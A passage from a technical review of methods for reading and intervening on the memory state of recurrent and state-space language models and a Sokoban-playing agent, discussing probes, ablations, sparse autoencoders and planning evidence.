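Since a recurrent network has no useful response times, a switching cost would have to appear as a weaker gate, a smaller write or more errors just after the instruction changes. The first layer's gate can't show such a cost, because its input represents only the current token. Its value at "store" is the same whether the previous instruction was "store" or "ignore", and its value at the symbol O doesn't depend on the instruction before it. This holds despite the short convolution, which in Gated DeltaNet feeds the keys, values and queries but not the gates. The first-layer gates should therefore be identical in the two matched runs, which would be a useful check that the recording works.

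*Attention as Conditioning* (2025) applies similar reasoning to blocking, another experiment from psychology. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. An additive memory whose decay depends only on the current token shows no blocking, because the later tokens, and hence the gates, are the same with or without the earlier training. Blocking does occur under the delta rule, because the correction depends on what the memory already predicts. A difference in write size after a switch would therefore not be evidence of a switching cost in the gate.

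The second layer's gate can depend on history through the first layer's output, but the basic task doesn't require this. Each trial has its own instruction, so a well-trained model can ignore the one from the previous trial. Any drop in performance after a switch would come from old instructions interfering with new ones.

A small change to the task would make the model more likely to perform worse after a switch of instruction than after a repeat. Suppose each instruction applies until the next one, as when a teacher says "write this down" and later "you needn't write this down". The model now has to keep the current instruction in memory. Suppose the first layer stores it as $m$, with 1 for "store" and −1 for "ignore", and each new instruction replaces 80% of the old value. If the second layer's gate is $\sigma(4m)$, a "store" instruction after a long period of ignoring gives $m = 0.6$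 and a gate of 0.92. Repeating the instruction gives $m = 0.92$ and a gate of 0.98.

The penalty for opening the gate in this example is 0.06, which comes from incomplete updating in the layer below. Researchers could test that explanation by replacing the first layer's state with one from a run that had been in "store" mode all along. If the penalty disappeared, that would show the old instruction had caused it. In a hybrid model, an attention layer could look up the latest instruction directly, so the same task might produce no switching penalty even if the recurrent layers still gate what they store.

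## Methods for reading what was written to the state

A researcher might claim that a model's state contained the location of Maya's notebook, that the state kept the location through several pages about her day at the office, or that the model used it to answer a question. A probe on a single state can show that it contains the location. Showing that the state kept the location requires measurements at several points in the text, and an intervention can show that the model used it.

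### Rebuilding the text from the state

A probe tests for one variable that the researcher chose in advance. Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, tried to recover whole texts instead. They ran texts of 4 to 256 tokens through pretrained Mamba models and kept only the final recurrent state and the contents of the short convolution. They then trained a second Mamba model, the decoder, to reconstruct the original text starting from these. They kept the first model's weights fixed, so the test measured what it had learned to store through ordinary language modelling.

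For a model with 130 million parameters, the overlap between the original and the reconstruction was 98.6 out of 100 for texts of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256. To find out which tokens went missing, Hossain and colleagues calculated an omission rate for each:

$$\text{omission rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{occurrences in the reconstruction}}{\text{occurrences in the original}}$$

In news text, numbers had the highest omission rate of any part of speech, and organisations had the highest of any type of name.

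| Omission rate | 130 million parameters | 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 50.8% | 22.7% |
| Names of organisations | 35.8% | 12.3% |

Most of the wrong numbers were two or three characters long, and the typical error changed two of the characters, so few were nearly right. The smaller model also did worse on 256-token texts of mathematics (an overlap of 41.6, against 69.7 for web text) and on tweets in African American Vernacular English (59.7, against 65.3 for the same tweets in Standard American English).

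Lack of space can't explain these losses. The smaller model's state has about 590,000 numbers, while 256 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 take only about 4,000 bits to store. Hossain and colleagues suspect that Mamba forgets what was rare in training. In a sample of its training text, each distinct number appeared 14 times on average, while each determiner, such as "the", appeared about 16,000 times.

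Another possible explanation is that the decoder, also a language model, guesses common words. It can guess many instances of "the" from the grammar, but it can't guess a telephone number, so some common words may appear in the reconstruction without being in the state. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder may also fail to read content that is there. The overlap fell to 0.5 when they used random strings of 256 numbers, but such strings are both impossible to guess and unlike anything the decoder had learned to reconstruct. Giving the decoder the state from an unrelated text would show how much it can get right by guessing.

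The omission rate also ignores order. If a text puts Maya's notebook in the kitchen and her keys in the car, a reconstruction that swaps the notebook and the keys has an omission rate of zero. The study is also unclear about whether Mamba loses early or late tokens more often. The main text reports more omissions among early tokens, but the caption of the figure it cites reports more errors at late positions.

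### Decoding across time

To find out whether a memory lasts, neuroscientists often train a classifier on brain activity from one moment and test it on activity from other moments. If the classifier still works, the brain represents the memory in a similar way at both moments. If it fails, the memory may be gone, or the brain may represent it differently. Researchers can distinguish these cases by training a new classifier on activity from the later moment.

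In *Stable population coding for working memory coexists with heterogeneous neural dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Murray, Bernacchia and colleagues (2017) found that the firing of individual neurons in monkeys varied a lot during the delay, but some combinations of neurons represented the remembered stimulus in the same way throughout.

To run this test on a recurrent model, a researcher could write pairs of texts that differ only in whether Maya left the notebook in the kitchen or the car, followed by the same continuation. They would record the state at several distances, train a probe at each distance, and test every probe at all the distances. The accuracies below are invented.

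| Probe trained | Tested after 10 tokens | After 100 tokens | After 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| after 10 tokens | 98% | 74% | 52% |
| after 100 tokens | 76% | 96% | 81% |
| after 1,000 tokens | 51% | 80% | 93% |

The bottom right cell shows that the state still holds the location after 1,000 tokens, but in a different form. A researcher who trained only one probe, after 10 tokens, would wrongly conclude that the model had forgotten it by then. Because the continuations match, the later probes can't be picking up new clues from the text.

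Whether the form changes should depend on the update rule. If a head has a single decay and later writes don't interfere, the stored pattern shrinks but keeps its direction, so an old probe should work after rescaling. With a separate decay for each channel, as in Kimi Delta Attention, the direction changes too. Suppose the difference between "kitchen" and "car" is 4 in one row of the state and 3 in another, and the rows keep 90% and 10% of their values. The differences become 3.6 and 0.3, and a probe that relied on the second row will probably fail.

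### Looking for a silent memory

According to some theories, the brain can hold a memory with little detectable activity. Wolff, Jochim and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Dynamic hidden states underlying working-memory-guided behavior*. People remembered the angles of striped patterns while the researchers recorded electrical activity at the scalp. During the delay, the researchers flashed an image that contained no information about the angles. The brain's response to the image depended on the angle that the person was holding in mind, so a classifier could decode the angle from the response. An angle that the person no longer needed did not affect the response.

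The response shows that the memory was there, but the memory may have been active rather than silent. In *Pinging the brain with visual impulses reveals electrically active, not activity-silent, working memories*, Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021) reanalysed recordings of this kind with more sensitive methods and could decode the memories without relying on the flash. The flash may only have made the memory easier to detect.

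In a recurrent model, researchers can read the state directly, so they don't need a flash to find out whether it contains something. The method can instead show which inputs bring the content out. They would feed the same token to the model after the "kitchen" and "car" texts and compare the layer's outputs. If the states differ by $D$ once the layer has processed the token, and both runs compute the same query $q$, the outputs differ by:

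$$D^\top q$$

A full stop might produce almost no difference even when the word "notebook" produces a large one, so finding no difference with one neutral token is weak evidence that the model has forgotten. The test token also writes to the state, so researchers should restore a saved copy of the state before testing another token.

### Tracing an output back to earlier tokens

A state mixes the contributions of all earlier tokens, but the equations make it possible to separate them. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, did this by substituting each step of Mamba's update rule into the next. The output at token $i$ then becomes a weighted sum of the inputs so far. For one number in the state, the weight of token $j$ is:

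$$C_i \; e^{-a(\Delta_{j+1}+\dots+\Delta_i)} \; \Delta_j B_j$$

The last factor, $\Delta_j B_j$, is how strongly the model wrote token $j$. The middle factor is how much of that write survives the decay at each later token, and $C_i$ is how strongly the model reads this number at token $i$. Ali and colleagues call the full table of weights "hidden attention" because, like attention weights in a transformer, it shows how much each token draws on each earlier one.

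The method can separate the contributions in the earlier example, where a memory stored a 4 with a gate of 0.9 and then received three distractors. If the output is simply the state, the weights are:

| Input | Distractor gate 0.05 | Distractor gate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| the stored 4 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| first distractor | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| second distractor | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| third distractor | 0.05 | 0.30 |

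With the partly open gate, the 4 has about the same weight as the last distractor.

A Mamba layer produces one such table for every number in every channel's state. Ali and colleagues cite a small vision model with 384 channels, compared with three attention heads in a similar transformer. They average the tables over channels, but the weights can be negative, so opposite effects may cancel. The original method also covered only the recurrent part of a Mamba layer. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) extends it to the short convolution and the layer's other gating.

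The same substitution works for Gated DeltaNet, but the weights are easier to misread because a token can also erase what earlier tokens wrote. In an earlier example, a model stored 5 under one key and then wrote 2 under a similar key, and the first key returned 4.4. Hidden attention attributes 3.2 of this to the first token and 1.2 to the second. But without the second token, the first key would have returned 5, so the second token actually lowered the result by 0.6. To measure a token's whole effect, researchers have to remove its write and run the model again.

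### Why presence is not use

A model can write something strongly and never use it. What a write contributes to a later readout depends on its size, how much of it survives, and how well its key matches the query. Three invented writes show how these combine:

| Write | Size | Fraction that survives | Match with the query | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
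| C | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

C is the smallest write, but it matters most. Ranking tokens by the size of their writes would put it last.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information either. A probe can draw on every number in the state, while the model gets only what its queries retrieve, and later layers may not use even that. In the n-back experiments, for instance, probes could identify most of the lures that the models had wrongly accepted.

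Neuroscientists test whether the brain uses particular activity by disrupting it at a chosen place and time. In *Medial prefrontal activity during delay period contributes to learning of a working memory task*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2014) used light to suppress neurons in the prefrontal cortex of mice only while the mice had to remember something. This impaired the performance of mice still learning the task, but not of mice that had learned it well. The same kind of activity can therefore matter at one stage of training and not at another.

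In a recurrent model, the equivalent is to remove one association partway through the text. If $k$ is the key for Maya's notebook, with length 1, the researcher replaces the state $S$ with:

$$(I - k k^\top)\,S$$

If the model can then no longer locate the notebook, it was relying on the removed content. The result would be more convincing if removing content along a random direction did less harm, and if removing the notebook's content didn't affect questions about Maya's keys. This test is more specific than freezing a gate throughout a model, which shows that the gate matters but not which memory it affects.

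### Following a fact through Mamba

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, looked for the internal activity that a model with 2.8 billion parameters needs to recall a fact. They gave it a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", then swapped the name for Pelé, so that the answer changed from basketball to soccer. While the model processed the second prompt, they restored one piece of activity from the first and measured how far the probability of "basketball" recovered:

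$$\text{effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{swapped}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{swapped}}}$$

An effect of 0 means that the restored activity made no difference, and 1 means that it brought back the full original probability.

Across 400 facts, restoring a layer's activity at the last token of the name had a strong effect in the early and middle layers. After layer 46 of 64, only the last token of the prompt mattered. Restoring the output of a layer's recurrent part had a strong effect only in the later layers and at the last token of the prompt, which suggests that the recurrent part brings in information from the name there.

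In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) tested this transfer by setting the hidden attention weights between chosen tokens to zero in nine neighbouring layers at a time. This stopped the last token from drawing directly on the name in those layers, though other tokens still could. They used 672 facts, such as who owns Beats Music, that all the models in their main comparison had completed correctly.

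Cutting the link to the name in layers somewhat past the middle made the correct answer much less likely in Mamba, Mamba-2 and the transformer GPT-2. GPT-2 relied on the words that specify the relation, such as "is owned by", most in its early layers, whereas the Mamba models relied on them in later layers.

Endy and colleagues then cut either the third of the channels with the slowest decay or the third with the fastest. Cutting the slow channels did about as much harm as cutting all the channels, while cutting the fast ones did almost none. This fits the expectation that slow-decaying channels hold lasting content, and it is stronger evidence than a probe because the researchers intervened. Still, a knockout can show which link matters without showing what information passes through it.

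When Endy and colleagues stopped the last token from drawing on its own input in the last nine layers of Mamba, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. They could not explain this result, but it suggests caution about the knockout method, because some of a knockout's effects may come from pushing the model into an unnatural condition.

Both studies also concern facts the model learned in training. The prompt never mentions basketball, and Sen Sharma and colleagues could change the model's answer by editing its weights. The state carries information from the name to the end of the prompt, but this differs from remembering a location that appeared only in the text. The same interventions would work for Maya's notebook and would test more directly what the model wrote.

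### A bottleneck in layer 20

A different approach is to look for the part of a model that limits its performance. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how each layer of a 24-layer Mamba model with 130 million parameters uses its weights. Layer 20 stood out, with an entropy (a measure of how widely activity was spread) of 1.19, compared with 1.02 in the layer before and 0.92 in the layer after. Removing layer 20 also changed the model's output hundreds of times more than removing either neighbour.

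They found that 668 of the layer's 768 components varied strongly with the input. They removed each one in turn and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. Then they multiplied the 435 components whose removal hurt prediction most by 5, and another 155 by 2. Amplifying components chosen this way raised scores by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks, without retraining.

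The intervention shows that these components affect behaviour, but it is less clear that they form a bottleneck, because the intervention amplified 590 of the layer's 768 components (77%). The results for IFEval, a test of following instructions, are also inconsistent. Sunku Mohan and colleagues report that the IFEval score improved the most, by 17.5%, but another comparison in the same paper gives a score of 72.5% both with and without the intervention. In that comparison, amplifying random components reduced the score to 67.0%, so the choice of components did matter.

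They also retrained Mamba with several changes meant to remove the bottleneck, and it did better on long texts. But they made seven changes together, so the improvement can't confirm the diagnosis. The method also doesn't identify any content. A researcher could use it to choose which layer to examine for Maya's notebook, but would then need a probe or a swap to find it.

### A dictionary of writes

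*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) comes closest of the methods here to reading individual writes. It adapts the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a dictionary of patterns and represents each piece of internal activity as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope each pattern will have a recognisable meaning.

An ordinary dictionary doesn't suit Gated DeltaNet's writes. For one head's 128-by-128 state, each entry would consist of 16,384 numbers and could blend many writes, whereas the key and value of a single write have only 256 numbers between them. Young gave every entry the same form as a write:

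$$p\,r^\top$$

Here $p$ takes the place of the key and $r$ that of the value, so an entry can substitute for a write, and later queries can read it in the same way.

Young trained the dictionaries on states from Qwen3.5-0.8B as it read 5,000 web texts. The main dictionary covered a single head in layer 9 and had 2,048 entries, of which 316 were active on new text. Some had recognisable triggers, with one responding to punctuation beside the numbers in a list and another to pieces of names the text had just introduced.

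In the test, Young removed what the model had written at a chosen token, inserted the most active entry at the strength the autoencoder gave it, and let the model continue. A second run only deleted the write, and a third replaced it with a random entry at the same strength. The table shows how far each change moved the model's predictions from the original, measured by median KL divergence, where 0 means no change.

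| Layer | Learned entry | Write deleted | Random entry | Learned entry beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The learned entry came closer to the original than deletion did at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions. The random entries did worse than deletion, so replacing the original with an entry of similar strength was not enough. But the learned entries were still far from perfect substitutes, particularly in layers 1 and 17.

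The ranking is more reliable than the effect sizes. In layer 9, deleting one write typically changed the predictions by 1.09 nats. But in a test on 20 passages, deletions wherever the 222 entries most similar to real writes were active raised the model's loss by 0.005 bits per token. Given that similarity, it seems unlikely that both numbers describe typical deletions.

Giving the entries the form of a write may also matter less for learning them than for testing them. Young trained an ordinary dictionary on the same head and then reduced its entries to that form. These entries beat deletion 91.36% of the time, compared with 91.25% for entries that had the form from the start. In Mamba-2, the method designed around its writes had a clearer advantage, with 82.85% compared with 76.30%.

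### Predicting what a write will do later

Young also derived a formula for how adding an entry to the state affects a later prediction. If the researcher adds the entry with strength $\varepsilon$, a token's logit, the score from which the model computes its probability, changes by about:

$$\Delta\ell \approx \varepsilon\;G\;(p\cdot q_t)\;(r\cdot u)$$

The derivation compares two runs, with and without the added entry. Later writes are the same in both runs, so subtracting one state from the other cancels them and leaves only the added entry. Each later token shrinks this entry and partly corrects it. If $p$ is nearly orthogonal to the later keys, the corrections hardly affect the entry, and $G$ is roughly the product of the decays. The query $q_t$ then retrieves the content $r$, which raises the logit to the extent that $r$ resembles the token's output vector $u$.

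Suppose the strength is 1, the decay is 0.99 per token, and the query comes 20 tokens later, so $G$ is about 0.82. If $p\cdot q_t$ is 0.5 and $r\cdot u$ is 2, the logit rises by 0.82, which multiplies the token's odds by about 2.3.

For one head, the formula matched the measured changes with an $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. Young's main text describes the formula as having no fitted parameters. In the appendix, however, Young fits a scaling factor to the measurements to account for what later layers do to the signal, so the 0.98 partly reflects that fit.

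The formula did less well in a harder test, in which Young used it to choose what to write at a single position to make a given token more likely. In 2,000 attempts, the token's logit moved in the predicted direction 84.6% of the time, but the correlation between the predicted and actual sizes of the change was only 0.162. The formula is therefore useful for predicting whether a write will raise or lower a token's logit, but not by how much.

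Larger edits to the state could change the model's output. For tokens the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th, Young wrote the chosen content at three positions in a row, at three times the strength of the model's own writes. The chosen token then appeared within the next 20 tokens in all 300 trials, compared with 33.3% without the edit. These trials reused 30 prompts, so they are not independent. The edit never worked for tokens that initially ranked much lower. These results show that editing the state can steer the model, but not that the model normally uses such writes to steer its own output.

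### Where the dictionary fails

The same training method failed at one head in layer 12 of a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, where the learned entries beat deletion in 48% of 600 cases, no better than chance. This dictionary reconstructed the state more accurately than the smaller model's did, so poor training does not explain the failure. Young trains the entries to reconstruct the whole state, which contains the remains of many earlier writes. An entry can do this well without resembling what the model writes at the current token.

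A DeltaNet model without decay failed in a similar way. Its best-matching entries pointed in almost the same direction as real writes, with a typical cosine of 0.997, but they beat deletion only 48.3% of the time. Young attributes this to old writes piling up in the state without decay, so that the entry captures their average rather than the latest write. An entry that looks like a write may therefore be a poor substitute for one. Conversely, one entry in Qwen3.5-0.8B had a cosine of only about 0.01 but beat deletion in about 94% of cases.

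Results for other designs were mixed. In a wider test on Mamba-2 with a suitable form of entry, the learned entries beat deletion 88.1% of the time. But the formula did worse than predicting the average, and edits based on it had no effect on the text the model produced.

The entries rarely recur, which is the most serious problem for interpretation. When Young trained the dictionary again from a different random start, fewer than 1% of entries had a close match in the other dictionary, although the proportions of different kinds of entry stayed similar. A researcher who finds an entry for newly introduced names can't assume that the model has a corresponding unit, because another dictionary may divide up the same state differently. Before interpreting an entry, it would make sense to check that several dictionaries yield the same description of what the model wrote at the same tokens.

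### Testing the methods on a known machine

Researchers studying the brain can't check their conclusions against a known answer. Jonas and Kording therefore applied methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, an early home computer processor that engineers understand completely (*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, 2017). A simulation can reproduce the state of all 3,510 of its transistors. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

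One experiment disabled each transistor in a chip in turn to test whether three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, because they perform simple operations, such as addition, which that game happened to need and the others did not. The experiment correctly identified which transistors were necessary but gave a misleading picture of what they did, since it made some look like "Donkey Kong transistors".

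An analysis of the chip's wiring had a similar problem. It sorted the transistors into several types, even though the chip has only one physical type. These types reflected real differences in how the transistors were connected, but Jonas and Kording conclude that such methods find interesting structure without revealing how the processor works.

Jonas and Kording's experiment with disabling transistors in a chip is a reason for caution about knockouts in Mamba, because a layer that matters for one fact may do something quite general. They expect that they would have learned more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Researchers can do something similar with a recurrent model by giving it matched texts that differ in one instruction or one location.

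The chip study did not include decoding across time or probing with a neutral stimulus, so it can't show whether either method would have done better. Researchers could test both on small recurrent networks with known mechanisms. For reference-back, they could set the weights by hand to build three networks, one that ignores a symbol by closing its gate, one that stores it under an unrelated key, and one that rewrites the old reference. A second team would then try to tell the networks apart without seeing how they were built. Researchers should not trust a method on Qwen or Kimi if it fails this test.

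### Two routes in a hybrid model

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, tested whether small hybrid models need both recurrence and attention. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, they skipped either all 18 Gated DeltaNet layers or all 6 attention layers. Each of the 36 blocks in Falcon-H1-0.5B has parallel Mamba-2 and attention paths, so they could switch off one path and leave the rest of the block intact. MMLU tests knowledge and HellaSwag tests common sense, and guessing would score about 25% on either.

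| Model | Removed | MMLU | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | nothing | 48.9% | 51.6% | 7.6 |
| | recurrent layers | 25.0% | 26.8% | 268,337 |
| | attention layers | 21.4% | 34.1% | 625 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | nothing | 56.8% | 51.2% | 5.6 |
| | recurrent paths | 22.4% | 26.5% | 295 |
| | attention paths | 22.8% | 36.9% | 17.7 |

Both models needed their recurrent and attention components to answer MMLU questions, but removing the recurrent component harmed ordinary text prediction much more than removing attention did. The comparison is fairest in Falcon-H1, which has equal numbers of recurrent and attention paths. In Qwen, recurrent layers outnumber attention layers three to one, and skipping a layer also removes processing unrelated to memory. Without its recurrent layers, Qwen predicted text worse than if it had picked tokens at random from its vocabulary, so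 removing them damaged more than its memory.

Borobia and colleagues also skipped random sets of layers in Qwen. This lowered benchmark scores about as much as skipping the same number of layers of one type. The near-chance scores therefore don't show that either type has a special role.

Skipping the six attention layers gave a perplexity of 625. Skipping six random layers gave an average of 41,154 over five random sets, but almost all of that average comes from one set, which included the model's first layer and had a perplexity of 204,370. The other four sets averaged 350. Apart from the first layer, then, the attention layers seem to matter somewhat more than a typical layer.

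These experiments show that hybrids depend on both components, but they can't show which one carries a particular fact. For Maya's notebook, a researcher could run the "kitchen" and "car" texts up to the question, then continue the "kitchen" run three times, with the recurrent states, the stored attention entries, or both replaced by those from the "car" run. If the answer changes to "car" when only the recurrent states are replaced, the model was relying on them. If it changes only when both are replaced, either one may be enough to preserve the original answer, and replacing them one at a time would make each look unused.

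## Whether the state shows tracked context and plans

If replacing only the recurrent states changes a hybrid model's answer from "kitchen" to "car", those states held a word from the text. They may also hold tracked context, which the model has to infer, or a plan, which is a sequence of actions it has yet to take. Each kind of content needs different evidence.

| Content | Example | Evidence required |
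|---|---|---|
| Record of past input | The text put the notebook in the kitchen | The state differs between matched "kitchen" and "car" texts, and swapping it changes the answer |
| Inferred fact | The user is a beginner but never said so | A probe works even when the clues are completely different, and changing the state changes how the model explains new topics |
| Plan | Push the box right twice, then down | The state predicts later actions better than the current input does, and changing it changes those actions |

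A probe for "beginner" might only detect a particular clue, such as the question "What is a variable?" The probe is more convincing if it also works on users who show their inexperience in other ways.

If a model's state contains a map and a destination, a powerful probe could work out the route itself, even if the state contains no plan. Researchers therefore use simple probes and compare them with probes that get only the current input. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also uses a probe that predicts every step of a route at once, because one that predicted the steps in order could use the early steps to work out the later ones.

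### An agent that pushes boxes

The strongest evidence of a plan in a recurrent network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid with walls. Looking ahead helps because the player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and can make the level unsolvable.

The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its layers are LSTMs laid out on a grid that matches the board. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, and the gates at a square depend on the 3-by-3 patch around it. The usual version has three layers and runs them three times before each move. It learns from rewards through reinforcement learning, and its designers gave it no model of the game or planning procedure.

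In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of probe on the agent's cell state, the part of an LSTM that carries its memory. One predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square, and the other predicts the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Either can also predict that this will never happen. Each probe used only the 32 numbers for its square, yet did far better than a similar probe trained on the board. When drawn over the board, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, sometimes with an arrow missing.

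Bush and colleagues then tried to change the agent's plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chooses the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the memory at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

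| Vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, learned | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, learned | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success varied a lot, so disturbing the short route may explain part of the effect. The clearest result is for boxes in layer 3. Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" edit at every step, so the experiment shows that the agent used the edited memory, but not that it would have kept the new plan without repeated edits.

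In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on their own DRC agent, using difficult standard levels instead of specially built ones. Editing the predicted direction of a box changed its movement as intended in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% if success meant that any of the three alternative directions worked. Edits to the agent's own direction succeeded in only 7.1% and 20.7% of cases by the same two measures. Edits that would have trapped a box often failed. Taufeeque and colleagues also changed the plan at only one square, so the rest of the memory was still inconsistent with the edit.

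### Plans that improve while the board stays still

Bush and colleagues forced their agent to stand still for five steps at the start of a level. The probes kept getting better at predicting its later moves during the wait. The board did not change, so the improvement had to come from computation on the recurrent state, and a record of past input alone would not explain it.

In the 2024 study, giving the agent six waiting steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. The box probe could also predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. When it wasn't made to wait, the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that circling gave it time to plan. At the start of a circle, the probe's F1 score, which penalises both missed moves and false predictions, was 51%, compared with 68% at similar times in other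 episodes. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60. This faster rise is weak evidence of planning, because a poor plan has more room to improve. Making the agent wait for six steps first removed about three quarters of its early circles, which is better evidence.

*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied similar probes to other recurrent Sokoban agents. A four-layer agent initially had a more complete plan than a two-layer agent, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves and solved almost as many levels. It apparently used its recurrent state to spread the planning over several moves. *HRM-Agent* (2025) reports similar but weaker evidence from an agent that navigates rooms with changing doors. Carrying the state over from the previous move seemed to let the agent reuse earlier computation.

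### How the gates build and drop a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read much of the plan without a probe. The three layers have 96 channels between them, each with one number per square. In the 59 they call path channels, a high number at a square generally means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction.

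One experiment tested whether the agent needed its stored plan by wiping what the path channels had carried over and letting the network recompute them from its latest observation. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and wiping 37 random path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The agent therefore relies on a plan it made earlier and can't fully replace it by looking at the board again.

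The gates follow the LSTM rule given earlier, except that the output gate runs from −1 to 1 and can therefore make a channel's output negative. They contribute to the plan in several ways:

- **Building.** Boxes, targets and the agent activate the output gates of nearby path channels, which starts short segments of path.
- **Extending.** The recurrent weights pass activity to the next square, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They act on the gates and on the new content. Weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so paths tend to turn only when something blocks them.
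- **Holding back.** Suppose one box must leave a square to the right now, and another must leave it downwards later. A long-term channel holds the later push. The current "right" activity keeps the write gate of the short-term "down" channel nearly shut until the first box has moved.
- **Dropping.** At a wall, the output gate makes the path channel negative. The same recurrent weights spread this negative activity back along the path and cancel it. Competing directions at a square also suppress each other, and the new observation after each move cancels the step just taken.

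Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account of how plans are dropped by finding moments when a planned step suddenly weakened beside a negative square. Making that square positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term channels. The lower figure makes sense if short-term plans often disappear through competition instead.

Fixing the forget gate at its average at the start of each step reduced performance by only 2.66%, while doing the same to the write gate, the new content or the output gate left the agent unable to solve any level. Fixing the cell state reduced it by 21.28%. Most of the plan seems to pass through the layer's output and back in through the recurrent weights, rather than staying in the cell, protected by the forget gate. The network cancels most abandoned plans with negative values, much as the original LSTM could clear a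 stored 5 only by adding −5. An investigator who looked for a dip in the forget gate would therefore miss them.

In one hand-made level, researchers wrote two unfinished paths into the agent's starting state. The longer path had 13 squares and the shorter had 7, and both were two squares from completion. The agent completed both and followed the longer one. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter was missing two, the agent followed the shorter one. This result comes from only one level, but it shows directly that content placed in the state can become the agent's plan.

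The two studies differ on whether this process is search, meaning that the agent compares several plans. The 2024 study found no sign that the agent gave each plan a value, and concluded with low confidence that it did not search. The 2025 study found rival paths active at the same time and a mechanism for choosing between them. Similar channels and weights appeared in four more training runs. However, 21 channels remain unexplained, as does what determines when the agent switches between boxes.

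### Beliefs about what is hidden

A Sokoban board is fully visible. Often, though, a model has to infer something that it can't observe directly. Suppose Maya moves between the kitchen, the office and the car, and a listener hears only sounds. To predict the next sound, the listener should keep a probability for each place and update all three after every sound. This set of probabilities is a belief state. If $b_t(s)$ is the probability of place $s$, and $T_x(s,s')$ is the chance that Maya makes sound $x$ while moving from $s$ to $s'$, the update is:

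$$b_t(s') = \frac{\sum_s b_{t-1}(s)\,T_x(s,s')}{\sum_{r}\sum_s b_{t-1}(s)\,T_x(s,r)}$$

The division keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Shai and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on sequences from a process with three hidden states. With a linear probe, they could decode the correct belief from the transformer's activity almost perfectly.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found similar results in LSTMs and other recurrent networks. In LSTMs, the decoded beliefs preserved the angles between the true ones, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99. Untrained networks did not show this pattern. Beliefs that depended only on the last three symbols fitted much worse, so the LSTMs seem to have carried information from further back.

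However, *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that Mamba maintained a belief distribution over five hidden states and an LSTM did not. Mamba's final layer formed a cluster for each hidden state, but a linear probe predicted the amount of uncertainty with an $R^2$ of only 0.40. The paper attributes the LSTM's failure to its "fixed gating", which is puzzling because an LSTM's gates also depend on its input. Differences in the tasks or training could explain why these results conflict with those of Riechers and colleagues.

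Successful decoding may also be misleading. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) used probes to edit the belief states in Shai and colleagues' transformer. An ordinary linear probe had a decoding error of only 0.00009, but editing along its directions barely affected the output. A probe that penalised large weights had a larger error, 0.004, but its edits changed the output almost exactly as the theory predicted.

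They explain this by the weight that a probe gives to each independent direction of activity:

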